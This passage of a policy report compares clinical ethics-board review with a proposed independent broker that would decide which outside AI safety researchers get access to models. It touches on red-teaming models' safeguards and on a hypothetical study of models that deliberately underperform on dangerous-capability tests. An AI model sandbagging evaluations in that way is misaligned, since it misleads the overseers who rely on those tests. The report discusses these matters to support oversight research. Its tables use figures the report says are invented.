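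Removing fees does not remove every pressure to approve research. The Health Research Authority's *Performance report* presents meeting a 60-day limit for every drug trial in England two years running as an achievement, and describes the agency's work as a contribution to economic growth. A government that wants more trials could push public committees to hurry, much as sponsors can push commercial ones. The system also depends on unpaid committee members, who gave more than 75,000 hours in England in 2024, according to the *Performance report 2024-25*, while the government was asking the agency to make savings.

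Without relying on volunteers, the United States could stop sponsors from choosing the boards they pay. Sponsors could pay a standard fee to a public office, which would assign each trial to a qualified board with capacity and pay that board the same amount whatever it decided. For federally funded studies, the funding agency can already name the board. Industry trials would need new rules, which the companies that now win this review work would probably oppose.

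Boards in such a system would have less reason to work quickly, so the office would need to set deadlines like the British ones. It would also need a way to correct mistaken refusals, since a sponsor could no longer try another board. An appeal to a second board would protect sound studies if the office chose that board and showed it the first board's objections.

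## What does this record suggest for approving AI safety researchers' access to models?

In late 2026, AI developers mostly decide for themselves which outside researchers may study their models, and how closely. An access broker, a body between developers and researchers that decides or advises on access, could take over part of that decision. The history of ethics boards is a good guide to how much work a broker would save and what work would remain, but a poorer one to the mistakes a broker would make. This is because a drug company wants its own study approved, while an AI developer may want a critical study refused.

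### How researchers get access now

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and study these models without asking. Other models run only on the developer's computers, and researchers usually reach them through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. This requires an account, which the developer can close.

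Developers also run programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offers up to $1,000 in credits for using its public models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The company checks that each proposal fits the programme's priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. It reviews applications every three months and issues credits to successful applicants four to six weeks later, so someone who just misses a review can wait about four months. The FAQ explains how to appeal if OpenAI suspends an account but mentions no appeal against a refused application.

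Fellowships offer more support but not necessarily deeper access. OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers in April. Fellows receive a stipend, mentoring and credits but cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, work on projects that match the company's research priorities and mainly use public APIs and open models. Anthropic also gives free credits to outside safety researchers, but the programme excluded unreleased models when the company described it in 2025.

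The company makes the final decision in these programmes. Under the rules of a related Anthropic programme, which gives credits to scientists, Anthropic chooses among applicants "in its sole discretion", and they agree to accept its decisions. This is reasonable for a company giving away its own product, but less satisfactory when the research might show that the product is dangerous.

Credits mostly pay for access that researchers could already buy, and some safety research needs more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

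- **Black-box access** lets researchers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
- **Grey-box access** also reveals some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word.
- **White-box access** opens up the whole model and lets researchers train it further.

Deeper access to a model helps researchers find dangerous abilities that they would miss using prompts alone. It also gives a careless or malicious researcher more to leak or misuse.

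Developers give deeper access mainly by invitation, and each decides how much to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-release tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It also cites pilots with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that evaluate models. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

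Access by invitation creates a conflict of interest much like the one at commercial ethics boards, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited again has a reason not to embarrass the developer.

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme the company is setting up with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos-class models, and says the first participants have enrolled. Although the programme is for biology research rather than safety research, it suggests that a developer may accept outside involvement in access to its models when misuse could be serious.

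### Safe harbours

Researchers may not need a broker if developers promise not to punish them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

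Longpre and colleagues made the proposal because companies' terms of service banned many of the tests safety researchers need to run, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from people who chose to do this work, so it cannot show how often suspensions happen or how many others avoided the work.

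Unlike ethics review, a safe harbour judges researchers by what they did, usually after they did it. This has clear advantages for a public model, since the public can already use it and making researchers wait months for permission would prevent little misuse. But how well a safe harbour protects researchers depends on who judges "good faith". Meta and Anthropic had reserved that judgement for themselves, a practice Longpre and colleagues wanted to end. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of their proposal.

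A promise not to sue does not give anyone access to a model's internal workings. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities, non-profits or government bodies authorise researchers who need advance permission. Each organisation would have its own API keys (codes that identify an account), approve its own researchers, and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Longpre and colleagues cite the University of Michigan as a precedent, since it acted as intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

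This would give the approving organisation a reason to be careful, which fee-paid ethics boards largely lack, but it could also make the organisation too careful. If a whole university could lose its access because of one person's misuse, it may turn down a risky but important project. Longpre and colleagues also warn that the arrangement could fail if developers work with only a few organisations or exclude their critics.

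Two proposals have called for independent review. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a single board to review requests for deeper access. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager proposed combining a special research API with review by a third party.

More recent work focuses more on the kind of access evaluators need. Charnock and colleagues want developers, evaluators and governments to use common access levels, so that they can at least agree on what a request means. A broker could match the depth of its review to those levels, as ethics boards do with exemptions, expedited review and full review. Black-box research on a public model might need no approval, while a request to retrain an unreleased model would get the closest scrutiny.

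Longpre and colleagues draw their main lessons from social media and computer security, not from ethics boards, so the comparison with ethics boards in the rest of this section is this report's own inference from the two records.

### Europe's experiment with independent vetting

The European Union already has public authorities that decide which researchers can see companies' private data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to approved researchers who study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or the spread of illegal content.

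Each EU country has a regulator for the Act, and the regulator where the company is based makes the decision. For most of the large companies, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which works like this for a company based in Ireland:

1. Researchers apply to the Irish regulator or to the one in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
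2. The Irish regulator checks their links to a research organisation, their independence from commercial interests, their funding, their need for the data and their security plans. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.
3. Within 80 working days, it either sends the company a formal request for the data or tells the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
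4. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would create significant risks to security or confidential information.
5. The regulator decides on those changes. If the company disagrees, it can ask for mediation, at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

The company can also go to court, and the regulator can end access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions, as the law firm Matheson explains in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

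Two parts of this procedure would suit an access broker. First, a company cannot object simply because a study might embarrass it. Second, commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may lead the regulator to set stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data on a secure system that logs what they do.

However, the procedure gives researchers fewer rights than companies. Only the company can ask for mediation, although the regulator may invite the researchers to join. The regulator must publish a summary of each request it sends to a company, but it does not have to publish one for applications it refuses. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether the regulator was rejecting weak applications or blocking good research.

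So far the system has been slow. Researchers could apply from 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, that regulators had still not approved any in mid-September. By then, even the most recent of those 49 applications was roughly 80 working days old.

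Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted data from TikTok to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the first day through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion was not binding, and the Irish authority refused them 114 days later. *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that they failed five of seven criteria. They could not prove they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

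Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, and they now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. That is good advice for a large university, but a small non-profit may have no such staff, so a demanding application process can unintentionally exclude capable researchers.

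Under Article 40, the Irish regulator decides for most platforms, but Bruns notes that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. In American single-board review, by contrast, a study needs only one approval, and many boards compete to give it. Researchers under Article 40 therefore depend heavily on one office and still have to repeat the paperwork.

The system now applies to one AI company. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot covered by these rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). Researchers may then be able to request data about how people use ChatGPT or how OpenAI moderates it. Article 40 covers data that a company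 holds about its service, so it probably will not give researchers an unreleased model to test.

### One project, four developers

Suppose a university researcher suspects that some AI models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and wants to compare models from four developers. She needs grey-box access to see the probabilities behind each answer. She also needs versions of the models that do not refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. None of the four offers this to the public.

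If each developer decides separately, a researcher who wants access to models from four developers has to write four applications and meet four sets of criteria. She may also have to accept four different rules about what she can publish. With a broker, she writes one application, and one group of reviewers judges whether the research is worthwhile and whether she can be trusted with the access.

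Each developer would still have work to do:

- **Security.** It has to limit what she can see, keep a record of what she does and close her account when the project ends.
- **Legal terms.** It has to agree with her university on confidentiality, publication and who is liable for a leak.
- **Computing.** It has to set up the special versions of its model and provide enough capacity to run them.

Charnock and colleagues warn that this takes staff time, and that developers may lack people with the right experience. They suggest common standards and a named contact person at each company. A broker could help by negotiating standard terms, as SMART IRB did for hospitals. But experience with single-board review showed that a quick approval helps little if the institution then takes months to finish its own checks.

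The arrangements also differ in what happens when a reviewer makes a mistake. In the table, whose numbers are all invented, each reviewer wrongly refuses 20% of sound projects and wrongly approves 10% of dangerous ones, and all reviewers judge independently. A researcher who can choose her broker tries a second one after a refusal.

| | Four separate approvals | Broker chosen by the researcher | One designated broker |
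|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4 | 1, or 2 after a refusal | 1 |
| Sets of security, legal and computing work | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sound project gets all four models | 41% | 96% | 80% |
| Sound project gets no model | 0.2% | 4% | 20% |
| Dangerous project gets at least one model | 34% | 19% | 10% |
| Dangerous project gets all four models | 0.01% | 19% | 10% |

Separate approvals work badly for this researcher because her comparison needs all four models, and she has only a 41% chance (0.8^4) of getting them all. They would work very well if she needed just one model, since at least one of the four developers would almost certainly approve her request.

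Separate approvals may also be a poor way to prevent misuse. In a clinical trial, a hospital that wrongly approves a dangerous study endangers only its own patients. But someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack may need only one model. Protection then depends on the least careful of the four developers, and the chance that at least one approves the request is 34%.

A designated broker does better on both counts in this example, but its mistakes affect all four models. A wrongful refusal ends the project, and a wrongful approval could expose four companies' secrets. If an appeal process reversed half of the wrongful refusals, sound projects would succeed 90% of the time. If it also reversed 5% of the correct refusals, the share of dangerous projects approved would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

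Letting the researcher choose her broker gives sound projects the best chance of getting all four models, and dangerous ones too.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the developers decide independently. If all four would refuse the same projects, for example because none of them likes a certain kind of criticism, four separate approvals would produce the same results as approval by one designated broker, but with more forms for the researcher to fill in.

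They also assume that developers accept the broker's decision. If the broker only advises and each developer then decides for itself, the researcher needs five approvals. At the same error rate, a sound project would get access to all four models only 33% of the time, which is worse than having no broker. Hospitals created a similar problem when they repeated the review an outside board had already done. A broker therefore needs a clear agreement with developers about the grounds on which they can still refuse access. Article 40's short list of permitted objections is a useful example.

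### Pressure to refuse

An access broker that depended on developers for income would face different pressures than an ethics board paid by sponsors does. Developers might welcome research that improves their products or reassures the public, and resist research that could lead to a lawsuit or delay a release. The broker could then be too lenient with friendly researchers and too strict with critical ones.

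There is some evidence of such favouritism. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. Longpre and colleagues attribute this partly to a backlog of applications and too few staff, which could produce the same pattern even if the company had no wish to silence critics. We also can't tell from an impression how applicants without connections would have fared under a fair process.

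Social media provides firmer evidence. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and the platforms handle these applications themselves. Bruns writes that their procedures vary widely and are not always responsive. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The Commission counts that case among its efforts to enforce access to public data.

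Developers can also have good reasons to refuse access. Some kinds of grey-box access may let a researcher work out a model's size and structure, and details of its safety filters could help criminals get past them. An outsider often cannot tell whether a developer refused a project to prevent a leak or to avoid bad publicity. A broker that saw the developer's evidence could tell more often, provided the developer did not choose or pay the broker.

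Taking the choice of board away from the applicant might be enough to stop ethics boards from competing on leniency. But to prevent conflicts of interest in AI access, neither the researcher nor the developer should choose the reviewer when the risks are high. Developers could pay into a common fund, in amounts that don't depend on how many projects the broker approves, and an independent office could assign each application to a reviewer.

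### Other limits of the comparison

An ethics board protects known people, who can usually refuse to join a study, and it can stop the study if they are getting hurt. A decision about access to a model mainly protects people outside the project, who never agreed to any risk. A broker can close a researcher's account, but it cannot take back a stolen model or a method for bypassing safeguards once it has spread.

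Under federal rules, ethics boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of using a study's findings. Those effects would be one of an access broker's main concerns, because it would have to judge whether criminals could use the results and whether the public would be worse off without them. Experience on an ethics board would not prepare someone to answer either question, so a broker would need people who understand AI security.

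An American trial may involve dozens of hospitals out of thousands, while only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so a broker would save less duplicate work on each project. Using the invented figures given earlier for hospitals, four separate reviews would take 120 hours, while a shared review would take 135.

But a permanent broker could agree its terms with the four developers once and use them for every project. Without the 60 hours of setup, the shared review would take 75 hours. WCG has contracts with thousands of institutions, but an access broker would need perhaps half a dozen contracts to cover most of the leading models.

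Having so few developers also gives each of them more power. A trial that loses one hospital can often recruit another, but nobody else can supply OpenAI's models. A developer that disliked the broker's decisions could leave a voluntary arrangement, and the broker could do little about it. Social media companies have already withdrawn access that researchers relied on. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. A broker would need a law or a binding contract to be sure of keeping access open.

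### The case for one broker

A single broker makes the most sense for research that compares several developers' models, or that needs access so dangerous that one careless approval could do serious harm. It could apply the same standard to every developer and prevent researchers from seeking out the most lenient reviewer. It could also notice a pattern of small violations across several companies, as a local ethics board could notice one across a single investigator's trials.

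A single broker might also stand up to developers better than a university could. A company can easily ignore one professor's complaint about a refused application, but it would find it harder to ignore a body that handled all such applications and published how often and why each company objected.

Specialists in AI security are probably scarce. One organisation could hire enough of them to review difficult projects properly, while several small brokers might each have only one expert or none.

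### The case for several

The main argument for having several brokers is that if there is only one and it falls behind, researchers have nowhere else to go. In June 2026 PhysioNet, which controls access to medical research data, warned applicants to expect significant delays because of staffing changes in its research group (*Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access*, 2026). StrokeNet's ethics board had similar staffing problems, and Ireland's regulator handles most of the EU's Article 40 applications. Delays matter more in AI than in most fields, because a developer may replace a model before the review is finished.

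Poor judgement could be worse than delay. A single broker that misunderstood a new kind of research, or that developers had influenced, could block that research at every company. The mistake would be hard to discover because the blocked studies would produce no results. With several brokers, another might approve a similar project and show that the first had been wrong.

Confidentiality is another reason for caution about a single broker. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A broker that held four companies' security details would also be an attractive target for thieves. Separate brokers would each hold fewer companies' details, and developers might trust them with more information.

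Several brokers could operate without competing for applicants. One website could assign each project to a suitable broker and send any appeal to a second one, much as the British system does for ethics committees. A broker's approval would cover all the developers involved. This would keep most of the savings of a single application while allowing a second broker to correct a mistaken refusal.
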